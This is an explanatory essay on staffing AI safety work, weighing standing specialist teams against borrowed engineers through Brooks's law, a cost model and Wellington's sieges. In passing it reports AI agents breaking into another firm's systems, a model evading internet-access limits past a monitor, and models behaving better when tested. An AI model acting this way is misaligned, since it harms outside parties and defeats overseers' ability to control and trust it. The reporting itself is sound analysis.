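# Dedicated Safety Specialists and Borrowed Engineers in AI Labs

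## The question and the ways a lab can staff safety work

AI labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable AI models, need people who can tell whether a model is dangerous and keep it under control. A lab can employ such people permanently, or it can move ordinary software engineers onto the work when something goes wrong. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* recounts how, in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own, using software tools) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After an incident like that, somebody has to reconstruct what the agents did, fix the vulnerability they used and check every other test environment for the same fault. If the lab has a permanent team for this, it has also been paying that team in the months when nothing went wrong. Otherwise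 it has to take engineers off a product, which delays it, and they spend their first days or weeks learning the work.

### Three kinds of safety work

How much those engineers have to learn depends on the job. Alignment and safety researchers look for ways to train a model to do what its developers intend, and to check that the training worked. They design experiments, run them on models and argue about what the results mean. Newcomers have no agreed specification to work from. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's launch safety reports until he resigned in early October 2026, complains that the industry has not defined alignment, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-OpenAI engineer says AI needs layers of safety, like nuclear plants*.

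Evaluation means testing a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour, and running the environments in which the tests take place. Much of this is software engineering. The rest requires knowledge of the danger itself. For example, someone writing a test of whether a model could help make a pathogen needs to know which steps a trained microbiologist finds hard. Evaluators also have to allow for a model that recognises a test and behaves better during it than it would in use. Robinson says models are getting better at this.

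Security staff protect the lab's models, code and networks from intruders, and now also have to stop the lab's own models from getting out. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, has separate headings for containing models in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) during research, testing alignment and monitoring behaviour once the lab uses a model internally, preventing misuse after release, and responding to incidents.

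In practice the three overlap. If an agent escapes a sandbox during a test of its hacking ability, the leak is a security fault in evaluation equipment, and why the agent looked for a way out is a question for alignment researchers. A good network engineer from the product side could perhaps fix the leak within days but would have little to say about the agent's training. Labs have not always divided their teams by skill. In December 2023, according to *Глава отдела безопасности OpenAI покинул компанию* in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, OpenAI had one team, Safety Systems, to prevent misuse of its existing models, and another, Superalignment, to develop safety standards for future models smarter than people.

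### Five staffing models

A standing specialist team is a group that works mainly on safety, evaluation or security and that the lab keeps even when there is no crisis. OpenAI's Preparedness team began as one. According to Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026), the company set it up in 2023 to assess catastrophic risks from its most advanced models, including cyberattacks, biological threats and models that act with greater autonomy.

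An embedded specialist does similar work from inside a product or research team. For example, a security engineer might sit with the group building a coding agent, attend its design meetings, and question the permissions it wants to give the agent before anyone has written the code. She hears about bad ideas early, but she may report to the manager responsible for a launch she wants to delay.

A trained reserve is a group of people with other jobs whom the organisation names in advance and drills regularly for an emergency role. On-call firefighters in small British towns, for example, train on a fixed evening and leave their ordinary jobs when the alarm goes. A lab might have twenty infrastructure engineers rehearse every quarter for shutting down a runaway agent.

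A borrowed engineer is a general engineer without such practice whom the lab moves temporarily from other work onto safety, evaluation or security. For example, someone from the payments team might spend six weeks repairing the network rules of test environments and then return to payments. A mass reassignment is a single order that moves many engineers in this way for a limited time, as happened at both Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026. A careful order includes exit criteria, the conditions a reassigned team must meet before it returns to its earlier work. Without them, the reassignment ends on a set date whether or not the work is finished.

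Outside specialists work for another organisation and come in for a defined task. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four groups that study AI models: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes these groups' staff as embedded, although OpenAI does not employ them. Apollo is to put six people inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would catch it. METR has two assessments, one of alignment and one of monitoring, both centred on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

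The advantage of outsiders is independent review, which means checking by people whose pay, promotion and deadlines do not depend on the project they check. How independent they are in practice depends on the terms they work under. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it some other way. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, praises the choice of assessors but objects that these terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September.

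In practice, labs mix these models and often change the mix. According to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, an OpenAI spokesperson said in 2025 that preparedness work was now spread across several teams dealing with capabilities, evaluations and safety mitigations, and that a Safety Advisory Group, whose leaders rotate on one-year terms, handled all governance. The effect on the Preparedness team itself is disputed. In the roughly two years to late 2026, OpenAI used permanent safety staff, risk work spread among other teams, borrowed engineers and outside assessors. Individuals also move between safety and other work. Aleksander Madry led Preparedness, moved to a role in AI reasoning in mid-2024, left the company in May 2026 and announced in October that he was coming back to work on safety risks.

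### What people in the field have argued

Robinson makes the most detailed recent case against the way labs staff this work. He spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches and led the drafting of its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company assesses and manages severe risks. He explained why he left in an essay for The Atlantic.

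He criticizes what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. According to the Israeli newspaper Globes, in *בכיר נוסף עוזב את OpenAI ומזהיר*, he argues that trial and error more or less guarantees occasional errors, that these get worse as models grow more capable, and that after a bad enough one there may be no second attempt. Mint quotes his description of the culture behind this practice, which begins with "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise". A lab that plans to borrow engineers when it needs them holds much the same belief.

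To keep one person's mistake from leading to disaster, Robinson wants labs to run more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" (quoted in Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*). He writes that labs now work with "far less redundancy and rigor" (quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*). He does not think they can develop the missing discipline on their own: "AI companies don't know how – but other people do" (quoted in Constantin (2026), *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). His first demand is therefore that AI companies rely more on the safety expertise of other fields.

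Robinson's second demand fits a little awkwardly with his first. He says that before anyone builds much more capable systems, there must be new science to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is watching. Reactors don't behave better when they are being inspected. If models do, a reactor engineer can teach a lab a lot about backup systems and planning, but less about alignment. Together, his demands are an argument for two kinds of specialist, only one of which exists in other industries.

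OpenAI answered that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring of its models. It also said, in the statement Mint carries, that it pauses training or holds back models "when we need to slow down". As reported, the reply describes controls but not whose expertise the company uses. The four assessors it signed up six weeks later all come from the AI field.

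Andy Jones, who worked at Anthropic, made nearly the opposite complaint in 2021. OpenAI had released GPT-3, an early large language model, the year before, and people worried about AI could now run experiments on a real system instead of only making predictions. The experiments needed hundreds of thousands to millions of lines of custom software, and few people in AI safety had bothered to learn to write it. Anthropic wanted more researchers too, Jones wrote, but a shortage of great engineers was what limited its safety work. Every engineer then at the company had been a great software engineer before coming to AI safety. Applicants had to be able to write a substantial contribution to a major machine-learning library, or to reach that level with a month or two of effort. Prior knowledge of safety was a bonus, but Jones also wanted a thoughtful answer when he asked applicants what they thought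 of AI and its future.

Jones described the systems of 2021 as weak, but in September 2026 OpenAI rated its model Astra "Critical" for cyber capability, the first time it had assigned that level. According to Infobae, the rating means that with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. An engineer's carelessness could spoil an experiment in 2021, but with a model like Astra in the sandbox it could also cause a security breach in someone else's systems. Jones was also writing when the field had few experienced people to choose from, and he was recruiting for permanent jobs, so his engineers had time to become specialists. His argument supports hiring generalists for safety work much more strongly than it supports lending them out for six weeks.

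Other people care less about a safety worker's background than about where that person works. Some want risk work done alongside the people who build the systems, because those people make important decisions long before a central team sees a finished model. OpenAI's 2025 arrangement fits that view, whatever the company's reasons for it. Some security practitioners go further and want safety staff in every organisation that deploys AI, such as a bank that uses it to score loan applications or a hospital that uses it to sort patients. They argue that harm arises in use and that a lab cannot foresee every use. They cite American bank regulators, who have advised banks since 2011 to have informed, objective people challenge the models they rely on, even when a vendor built them. These practitioners concede that some work, such as studying a model's internals, needs access that few people outside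 the labs have.

### Where the positions disagree

Much of this disagreement is about values and pace, which evidence will not settle. But the positions also imply different answers to four factual questions.

Ramp-up time is the period before a newcomer's contribution outweighs the supervision they need and the mistakes they make. Its length could decide whether a lab gains any work from a reassignment of a month or two. Jones's test suggests that a strong engineer can become useful fairly soon. But Robinson admires industries that built up their safety practice over decades, which suggests that a good part of it cannot be learned in a few weeks. Ramp-up time may well differ between repairing a sandbox and judging an alignment experiment.

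Staffing choices also affect which problems get noticed. A general engineer will spot a broken access rule but may miss a test that runs perfectly and measures the wrong thing. However, the people who built a system know where they took shortcuts, and a specialist from a central team may never hear of them.

Safety specialists are of little use if nobody listens to them. Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, resigned in 2024, saying the company put "shiny products" ahead of safety (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). Robinson's complaint was partly that his team was so busy developing and testing systems that it had very little time left for large changes, according to Playtech's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate*, which draws on Business Insider. Three other safety researchers wrote to OpenAI's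 board and safety committees, asking the company to suspend development of models that would be harder to monitor. OpenAI later dismissed them. It denies that their concerns had anything to do with the dismissals, according to Reporter.gr's *H OpenAI αρνείται ότι απέλυσε ερευνητές που προειδοποιούσαν για τους κινδύνους*, and Kommersant describes an accusation that they passed confidential information to a safety organisation. This evidence is probably skewed, because people who leave in protest are not impartial and specialists who got their way seldom write about it. But if Leike's charge is even half right, it weakens the case for standing teams as labs now run them. A borrowed engineer acting on the chief executive's orders might get more done than an expert whom managers have learned to ignore.

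Borrowing engineers also works only if somebody notices the crisis in time. Globes reports that, after the Hugging Face incident, a model in training got around limits on its internet access. The monitoring system should have shut the model down automatically, but it only alerted staff. Kommersant reports that in September 2026 an OpenAI representative attributed the company's incidents to a lack of measures for detecting misaligned behaviour and to models advancing faster than expected. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. No court has tested that claim yet. If the number is right, a lab that moved people only after an incident as public as Hugging Face would have had no extra staff for most of the others.

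Nobody has published a controlled comparison of labs that keep safety specialists and labs that borrow engineers, and with so few labs it is hard to see how anyone could. The evidence has to come from several other sources. Simple arithmetic about cost and delay can show how often crises must happen to justify a permanent team. Evidence on ramp-up time comes from the histories of armies, which have had to choose between keeping trained engineers in peacetime and improvising them in war, and from statistical studies of how newcomers affect a team's work. Accident investigators have often had to ask whether a company had safety staff and whether managers listened to them. Mass reassignments at software and AI companies are the closest parallel to borrowing engineers for safety work. There is little evidence on whether AI labs listen to their specialists beyond the record of the labs' own safety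 teams, much of it from people who have left them.

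## When a permanent team is worth its cost

Whether a permanent safety team is cheaper than borrowed engineers depends on how often crises happen and how many expensive days the lab loses while the borrowed engineers learn the work. Software managers have argued for half a century about how long that learning takes and who pays for it.

### Why extra engineers can slow a team down

Fred Brooks managed the development of a large IBM operating system in the 1960s. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), he argued against measuring work in man-months, a unit that treats two people working for three months the same as six people working for one. He wrote that the two teams cost the same but don't make the same progress. People and months are interchangeable only when workers can divide a task without talking to one another, as they can when reaping wheat. His rule for software, which he called Brooks's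 law, is that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later."

Someone who joins a project has to learn its technology, goals and plan, which takes time from the work of whoever teaches them. Brooks assumed that this training time rises in proportion to the number of newcomers. Coordination can grow faster, because a team of n people contains n(n−1)/2 pairs who might need to talk, or 45 pairs for 10 people and 435 for 30. Few teams need every pair to talk, so the number that do is usually lower. In *Propositions of The Mythical Man-Month*, a chapter he added in 1995, Brooks also counts the work of dividing the job up again, which disrupts people who have already started on their parts.

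Suppose ten specialists receive twenty borrowed engineers after a breach, and each newcomer takes up half of one specialist's time for the first month. All ten specialists then spend that month teaching full time, and their earlier work stops.

In a smaller case from Brooks, three people have four months to finish a task that should take twelve man-months, and they reach the first monthly milestone a month late. With nine man-months of work and two months left, the manager adds two people, and one of the original three spends a month training them. If training were the only delay, the five would then have one month to do seven man-months of work. Brooks writes that substantially more than seven remain, because dividing the job among five people wastes some finished work and makes testing longer. He concludes that the project finishes just as late as if nobody had joined.

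Training alone doesn't produce that result. The original three would finish at the end of the fifth month, while five trained people would finish seven man-months of work in 1.4 months, more than two weeks sooner. For Brooks to be right, redividing the work and testing it for longer must take roughly three more man-months. That is plausible for an operating system, where every part interacts with many others, but he assumed this without measuring it.

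### When adding people works

Brooks admitted that he was "oversimplifying outrageously". In *The Mythical Man-Month after 20 Years*, another chapter from 1995, he reviewed what others had since found. Abdel-Hamid and Madnick built a mathematical model of a medium-sized software project and concluded that adding people to a late project always makes it more expensive, but doesn't always delay it further. It is safer to add people early, because newcomers cause an immediate loss that takes weeks to recover. Stutzke tested a simpler model against a real project that had fallen behind, doubled its staff halfway through and still met its original date. Brooks kept his law as a rule of thumb, to stop managers from adding people by reflex.

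Steve McConnell, a software consultant, repeated Brooks's law for years before he stopped believing it. McConnell (1999), in *Brooks' Law Repealed?*, calls the month of training in Brooks's example "absurdly conservative", because three people could hardly have produced enough in two months to need a month of explanation. He also points out that late projects are usually much later than their managers think. A manager who expects to finish in three weeks turns down help, but six months later the project is still unfinished, and newcomers would long since have made up for the time spent training them. He argues that the law holds only in a project's final phase. A critic writing for Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, argues that the law describes only bad management, since good managers know how to organise a larger team. That may be true, but it is hard to test if people judge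 managers by how their projects turned out.

The best data come from open-source software. *Big Data = Big Insights?* (Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues, 2022) studied more than 100,000 developers across 201 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. After adjusting for how much developers edited one another's code, doubling a team was associated with a 22 to 30 percent fall in average output per member, so the doubled team would still produce 40 to 56 percent more in total. Output per person was also much lower in teams whose members mostly edited other people's code, as borrowed engineers do.

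*Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024) describes a study that found the opposite, with output growing faster than team size, although this effect weakened above ten members. Gote and colleagues argue that a careless choice of projects can produce such results. *Oops!... I did it again* (2025) repeated their central analysis with four data-extraction tools and found lower output per person in larger teams with all four. Still, these are correlations among open-source contributors who come and go as they like, so they do not show what happens in the weeks after a manager sends twenty newcomers to help a team. Counting code changes is also a poor measure of safety work, because an engineer might spend a week finding one wrong permission.

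Some safety work is easy to divide. If a lab knows which fault let an agent out and has to check 300 test environments for it, a specialist can write a checklist and thirty engineers can take ten environments each, hardly needing to speak to one another. Borrowed engineers also need little training if they wrote the sandbox. Working out why the agent looked for a way out is much harder to share, because each finding changes what the investigators should look at next. Even simple repairs need a check by someone who knows the system. Brooks estimated that fixing a defect has a 20 to 50 percent chance of introducing another.

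Stutzke advised managers to choose newcomers who will work within the existing process and not try to improve it. That makes sense when a product is late. After a safety incident, though, the process may be at fault, and a newcomer who just follows it won't find that out.

Brooks's law also assumes that there is a team to join. Engineers borrowed by a lab with no specialists won't slow any down, but they will also have nobody to ask for help. The closest cases Brooks saw were about half a dozen projects that companies moved from one laboratory to another. None of the moves succeeded. Each new team in effect started over, even with good documentation and some of the original people. Brooks blamed the break-up of a group that had learned to work together, and researchers have since measured the value of that kind of familiarity. A lab that plans to borrow engineers in a crisis therefore has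 a reason to keep at least a few specialists for them to learn from.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A lab can pay $20 million a year for a standing team that responds to a crisis at once. It can instead borrow engineers, which costs nothing in advance but loses 60 days while they learn the work and fix the problem. Or it can train a reserve, like the rescue teams that mines draw from their own workforce. The reserve costs $2 million a year in drills and loses 20 days. Each lost day costs $2 million, perhaps because the lab has to keep its best model offline.

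Let p be the chance of a crisis in a given year. The average yearly costs, in millions of dollars, are then:

- standing team: 20
- borrowed engineers: 60 × 2 × p = 120p
- trained reserve: 2 + (20 × 2 × p) = 2 + 40p

Borrowing is cheapest if p is below 0.025, or less than one crisis in 40 years. The reserve is cheapest from there up to 0.45, or a little less than one crisis every two years, and the standing team is cheapest above that. If a reserve were not an option, the standing team would be cheaper than borrowing from about 0.17, or one crisis every six years. Much of the case for a permanent team therefore depends on whether a lab could drill a good reserve instead.

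The figures so far are for a crisis that everyone notices on the day it begins. A lab without specialists may take longer to see that anything is wrong, especially if the problem is a test that measures the wrong thing or an agent that hides what it is doing. Suppose this delay adds 30 days of losses, and that a standing team would have noticed at once. Borrowing then costs 180p and the reserve costs 2 + 100p, so the standing team is the cheapest option once p reaches 0.18, or about one crisis every five and a half years.

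| Yearly chance of a crisis | Standing team | Borrowed engineers | Trained reserve | Borrowed engineers, crisis noticed 30 days late | Trained reserve, crisis noticed 30 days late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 3 |
| 10% | 20 | 12 | 6 | 18 | 12 |
| 20% | 20 | 24 | 10 | 36 | 22 |
| 50% | 20 | 60 | 22 | 90 | 52 |

*Average yearly cost in millions of dollars, on invented figures.*

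The break-even point between the standing team and the reserve is the standing team's extra yearly cost, here $18 million, divided by the cost of the reserve's delay in one crisis. If a lost day costs $10 million instead of $2 million, the break-even point drops from 0.45 to 0.09 crises a year when everyone notices at once, and from 0.18 to about 0.04 when the lab without specialists notices a month late.

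Specialists can be slow to notice problems too. If the standing team took 15 days to spot the crisis, it would cost 20 + 30p and would be a better choice than the reserve only if p exceeded about 0.26. The team's equipment may also fail to act on what it detects, as when the OpenAI monitor that should have shut down a model only sent an alert.

A lab could also pay for detection separately. Suppose it spends $6 million a year on a small permanent group that watches for trouble and notices it at once, and $2 million on a reserve that does most of the repairs. This costs 8 + 40p, which is cheaper than every other option when p is between 0.10 and 0.30. A few specialists who notice problems early can be worth more than you would expect from such a small group, even if they could never handle a large incident by themselves.

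### What the example leaves out

In the example, specialists save nothing by preventing a crisis, because the standing team responds instantly and the crisis would have cost nothing. In reality, an escaped agent may do damage before anyone can respond. Suppose each crisis does $50 million of damage no matter who responds, and specialists prevent half of all crises. The standing team then becomes cheaper than the reserve at about p = 0.28 instead of 0.45, even if everyone notices at once.

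It also assumes that every lost day is equally bad and that the lab can pay for every loss. Robinson's objection to trial and error was that after a bad enough error there might be no second attempt. If one in a hundred drawn-out crises led to a loss of $10 billion, that would add $100 million to the average cost of each, more than twice the $40 million cost of the reserve's 20-day delay. Some harms, such as many deaths, have no sensible price. For those, a lab needs to decide how small a chance it will accept, which it can't do by comparing average costs.

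The example assumes at most one crisis a year. If there are more but they don't overlap, p can stand for the average number per year. With one crisis every year, the reserve costs $42 million and borrowing costs $120 million, compared with $20 million for the standing team. Two crises at once are worse than two in a row, because the twenty drilled engineers cannot staff both, and a standing team built for one emergency may also be too small. Many of the 80 incidents that California's attorney general alleges at OpenAI were probably far smaller than the crisis in this example. But if even one a year was that large, a standing team would be well worth its price on these figures.

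Specialists also do useful work in quiet years. They design new tests, examine models before launch and find weaknesses in sandboxes. If they also train the reserve, a lab that dismissed them would have to pay someone else to run the drills. But a team without enough to do may invent reviews that delay launches and make nothing safer. The example leaves out those delays too.

### Skills that fade between crises

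The reserve's 20 days are only realistic if its members remember their training. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) pooled 178 results from earlier studies of people who had learned a skill and then stopped using it. It gives military reservists, who may train only once or twice a year, as an example. After more than a year without practice, people's performance had fallen by well over one standard deviation from its level just after training, which would put the average person below roughly nine in ten of those who had just finished the course. Only three of the results covered such a long gap, and most of the research was done in laboratories, so the exact size of the loss is uncertain.

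People lost more of their mental skills than their physical ones (1.15 standard deviations against 0.75). They also retained tasks with fixed steps, such as preflight checks, better than open-ended ones such as problem solving, although Arthur and colleagues had expected the reverse. Members of a reserve who rehearse a fixed procedure for shutting down an agent would probably remember much of it, but they would be worse at diagnosing a fault that nobody had seen before.

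A newer and larger review, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), combines 1,344 results from 457 reports. Without practice, people lost half of their training gains in accuracy after about six and a half months, and half of their gains in speed after about thirteen. The skills had a physical component, so the figures may not apply to reading an agent's logs. If anything, the difference that Arthur and colleagues found suggests that engineers might forget faster. Quarterly drills would come well before the six-and-a-half-month mark, and annual ones long after it.

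If a lab stops drilling its reserve properly, the members gradually lose their skills. In the worked example, suppose they have forgotten so much that they take 60 days to respond, like any other borrowed engineers. The reserve then costs 2 + 120p, which is always $2 million more than borrowing. The lab may not notice, because the list of members looks the same whether or not they are in practice.

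Borrowing the same engineers repeatedly is also less useful than it looks, because they forget what they learned. An engineer who spent six weeks repairing sandboxes in one crisis will have lost much of that knowledge if the next crisis comes two years later, and the sandboxes will have changed by then. Permanent specialists use related skills every week, which should help, but they may rarely practise the emergency itself, so a team that has never had to shut down a runaway agent also needs drills.

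Arthur and colleagues cite earlier reviews in which the best protection was overlearning, or continuing to practise after first getting a task right. Their own data varied too little to test this properly. For a lab, overlearning would take engineers away from their products for longer, which might raise the cost of the reserve from $2 million to $4 million or $5 million. That is still far less than the cost of the standing team.

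### Who safety staff answer to

An engineer who knows how to find a problem may still have reasons to leave it alone. Suppose a lab borrows an engineer from the group building a coding agent, and she discovers that the agent's permissions are too broad. Fixing them would delay the launch by three weeks. In a month she will return to that group, and the manager whose launch she delayed will write her performance review. Even if nobody threatens her, she may be tempted to call the fault minor and suggest fixing it in the next release. A fixed return date adds to the temptation, because she gets credit for problems she closes before she leaves, while raising new ones only causes her trouble.

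Someone in a separate team, with its own managers and budget, has less to fear from that launch manager. Brooks makes a similar argument about software testing in *Propositions of The Mythical Man-Month*, where he writes that a project manager's "best friend is his daily adversary", meaning an independent testing organisation. He draws on his own experience and gives no data, but the reasoning is sound, because a manager under pressure to ship needs someone who has no reason to agree with him.

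The usual objection to a separate team is that it hears about designs too late and is easier to ignore. Managers may discount its warnings because its budget depends partly on others believing the models are dangerous. Leike had a team and a senior title, but still left OpenAI saying the company put products ahead of safety.

Having a separate safety team may also lead product engineers to stop checking for safety themselves. If that team examines only finished models, or only some of them, the lab could end up with less checking than before. Brooks noticed that teams on large projects tend to pursue their own targets and lose sight of what the user will experience. For example, if a product team counts launches and a safety team counts completed tests, perhaps nobody will ask whether a coding agent needed the permissions it was given. Borrowing engineers may work better here, because those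 who have spent six weeks cleaning up after a breach return to their own teams knowing how it happened.

Much of this argument concerns reporting lines, which a lab can change without changing how long anyone stays. A manager outside the product group can review a borrowed engineer's work, and someone with no stake in the launch can decide whether the reassigned team has met its exit criteria. A permanent safety team whose head reports to the launch manager is hardly more independent than the engineer in the example. But six weeks of protection won't help that engineer much if the same product manager decides on her promotion next year. Her authority also came from a chief executive who was paying attention to a crisis. Once the chief executive turns to other things, a permanent team may find it hard to get a hearing, but its members can raise the problem again.

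To keep other engineers from leaving safety to the specialists, a lab can make each product team fix the problems the specialists find in its work, using its own staff and time. For example, a team that gave an agent too many permissions would have to correct them itself.

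## Military engineers in the Peninsular War and the two world wars

Britain tried both permanent and improvised military engineers during the Peninsular War of 1808 to 1814, when it fought Napoleon's armies in Spain and Portugal. It started with a permanent corps of military workmen who knew little about sieges. Its generals borrowed infantrymen to do the digging, and in 1812 the government set up a school to train specialists. The future Duke of Wellington commanded the army for most of the war, which makes the sieges before and after the change easier to compare.

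### How a siege worked

*Sieges in the Long Eighteenth Century* (Daly, 2022) describes the standard siege method. An army surrounded the fortress and dug a long trench parallel to its walls, from which its guns fired at the defenders' guns. The attackers then dug forward, usually in a zigzag so that the defenders couldn't fire along the trench, and made a second parallel trench closer in, and sometimes a third. From there their heaviest guns could knock a hole in the wall, called a breach. Once the breach was wide enough for soldiers to climb through, the defenders had to surrender or face an assault.

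Infantrymen could do most of this digging if somebody showed them where. The last stretch, within musket range of the walls, was a job for sappers, soldiers trained to dig under fire. Miners tunnelled beneath the defences and blew them up. Thompson (2009), in *The Rise of the Scientific Soldier*, quotes a British engineer, Lieutenant Vetch, who laid out a trench with white cord less than 80 yards from the French at Badajoz in 1812. His men squatted along the cord and dug as fast as they could. The French killed seven of them in the first half-hour, before the rest had dug deep enough to be safe.

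The French routinely took specialists with them, and had 40 engineers, 238 miners and 1,082 sappers at their second siege of Saragossa. The British were also badly out of practice. According to Daly, when they began to besiege Badajoz in May 1811, they had not started a major land siege of a fortress town in continental Europe for almost two decades.

### A permanent corps in the wrong places

Britain did have soldiers who worked full time for its military engineers. Around 1770 William Green, the chief engineer at Gibraltar, could not find enough local tradesmen to work on the fortifications. He suggested moving skilled men from the garrison's regiments into a permanent unit, and in March 1772 a royal warrant created the 68-man Soldier Artificer Company. According to Connolly's *History of the Royal Sappers and Miners, Volume 1*, the company repaired damaged defences and worked on tunnels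 inside the Rock during the siege of Gibraltar from 1779 to 1783.

In 1787 the government raised six more companies for ports and garrisons in Britain and the Channel Islands, and called the whole body the Royal Military Artificers. Each company stayed in one place. Captain Charles Pasley, an engineer who took over the Plymouth company in 1811, complained that men grew old there, that discipline was lax, and that infantry regiments used the corps to get rid of their worst soldiers. The companies had no permanent officers to correct these problems.

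Connolly records that one of these companies fought at the capture of St Lucia in 1796, so Thompson's claim that none had gone on active service as a unit by 1811 is too strong. But whatever that company had learned was fifteen years old by the time Wellington needed it. Early in 1812 the corps had about 1,700 men, and 18 of them were at Wellington's siege of Ciudad Rodrigo. John Jones, an engineer who later wrote a history of the sieges, was angry that Britain maintained so many engineer troops but would hardly spare any for the field, because officials saw them as workmen for permanent buildings. The artificers were a standing team, but most had no practice at the work they would need to do in an emergency.

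Wellington couldn't simply send for artificers and engineer officers, because they belonged to the Board of Ordnance, a department separate from the army. The Duke of York had the same problem in the 1790s, when the Board could not supply the engineers he wanted for a campaign in Holland. In 1798 he set up the army's own Royal Staff Corps, which recruited soldiers who had served apprenticeships as carpenters, masons or miners and tested them in their trade. The corps built some excellent bridges for Wellington, but it had only about 500 officers and men, and sieges were not officially its job.

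### Borrowed diggers at Badajoz in 1811

Badajoz guarded the southern route between Spain and Portugal. The French captured it in March 1811, and Wellington wanted to retake it before they could send an army to protect it. He gave his engineers sixteen days. They thought an attack on the south side, which most officers preferred, would take twenty-two. Richard Fletcher, the chief engineer, therefore proposed a gamble. The army would first capture San Cristóbal, a small fort across the river that overlooked the town's castle, and then fire on the old castle wall from there.

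Fletcher had 21 engineer officers, two-thirds of all those in the Peninsula, and a few artificers who had never been taught siege work. The army lent him 184 soldiers, including carpenters and miners, some of whom practised digging for a few days beforehand. This was little training for dangerous work, and it put the engineers at greater risk. According to Pasley, Captain Dickenson died at Badajoz because he had to keep climbing onto the parapet to show a working party how to fix bundles of sticks in place.

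This siege would have failed even with better diggers. The army gave up only five days after surrounding the fortress, because a French relief force was coming. Tools ordered from Lisbon arrived on the last full evening of work. Five guns opened fire on San Cristóbal, and the French had disabled four of them by mid-afternoon.

The British returned two weeks later with more guns, but these were old brass ones, and most broke down from firing. The castle wall held up much longer than expected. Two night assaults on San Cristóbal failed, partly because the French cleared the rubble from the breach after dark and left the attackers nothing to climb. The assaults left 231 men killed or wounded. Wellington abandoned the siege on 10 June. In Thompson's summary of Wellington's explanation to the government, he blamed the guns and their carriages, the strength of the wall, the failure at San Cristóbal,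 the approaching French and the shortage of supplies, but not a lack of sappers. Thompson thinks both sieges failed for lack of time.

Wellington tried to create something like a trained reserve. In July 1811 he asked Captain John Burgoyne to train 200 infantry volunteers from the Third Division. But the division kept moving, and Burgoyne's diary hardly mentions any instruction. Wellington had to repeat the order in November. When the volunteers took part in a siege in January 1812, Fletcher found them "certainly useful, but far from expert". By March only about 120 were left. Their commanders had never released them from their ordinary duties for long enough. The same could easily happen to engineers in a lab's reserve if their product teams are behind schedule.

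### Success at Ciudad Rodrigo, and its price at Badajoz

The January siege of Ciudad Rodrigo took twelve days, with 19 engineer officers, 18 artificers and about 180 of the half-trained volunteers. Wellington had spent months bringing up modern iron guns. The fortress was weak, its governor put up little resistance, and the British captured an important outwork on the first night.

Inexperience still did damage. Lieutenant Skelton died standing on a parapet, urging soldiers to open the gaps the guns would fire through. The soldiers did the job badly, and many of the first day's shots flew over the town. The specialists made a worse mistake when they spent two nights building a battery behind the captured outwork before discovering that none of its nine guns had a line of sight to the target.

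Wellington then returned to Badajoz, this time with 24 engineer officers and 115 artificers. He again wanted to attack the south side, but Fletcher persuaded him not to, because the French had laid mines there and the army had too few skilled sappers and miners to deal with them. Where the army chose to attack instead, the French had dammed a stream and flooded the ground in front of the walls. The half-trained sappers tried to dig towards the dam, but they made slow progress and lost many men. An attempt to blow up the dam also failed, so the assault would have to go around the water.

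On the night of 6 April 1812, the main attacks on the breaches all failed. Other troops got in by climbing the castle wall and attacking another part of the town, and the fortress fell. Wellington's soldiers then sacked it, and their officers took two days to restore order. About 800 of the attackers died that night and 2,900 were wounded. Allied casualties for the whole siege came to about 4,800. Four of the 24 engineers died and eight were wounded.

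| Siege | Engineer officers | Artificers or sappers | Borrowed soldiers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badajoz, May 1811 | 21 | a few, not trained for sieges | 184 | abandoned |
| Badajoz, May–June 1811 | 21 | no figure | 265 requested | abandoned |
| Ciudad Rodrigo, January 1812 | 19 | 18 | about 180 | captured |
| Badajoz, March–April 1812 | 24 | 115 | about 120 | captured |
| Burgos, September–October 1812 | 5 | 8 | 81 | abandoned |
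| San Sebastián, July–September 1813 | 18 | over 300, from the new corps | no figure | captured at the second attempt |

*Specialists and borrowed soldiers at Wellington's main sieges, from Thompson.*

### Burgos

Five months later Wellington besieged the castle of Burgos. Fletcher had stayed behind to repair Badajoz, and Burgoyne had only four other engineers, eight artificers and 81 infantry volunteers. In less than three weeks, one of the five engineers was dead and another was wounded and out of action.

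The army had only three heavy guns and five short-barrelled ones, and it used a tenth of its round shot on the first day of firing, mainly learning that the short-barrelled guns could not shoot straight. So Wellington relied on mines, which untrained men dug with ordinary pickaxes. The first mine did less damage than expected, perhaps because the men had placed it against old foundations instead of the current wall. The storming party got lost in the dark and missed the breach, and there is no record of an engineer going along to guide it. The second mine worked well, and the army captured the outer wall but never took the castle. Wellington gave up on 20 October, after about 2,000 of his men had been killed or wounded.

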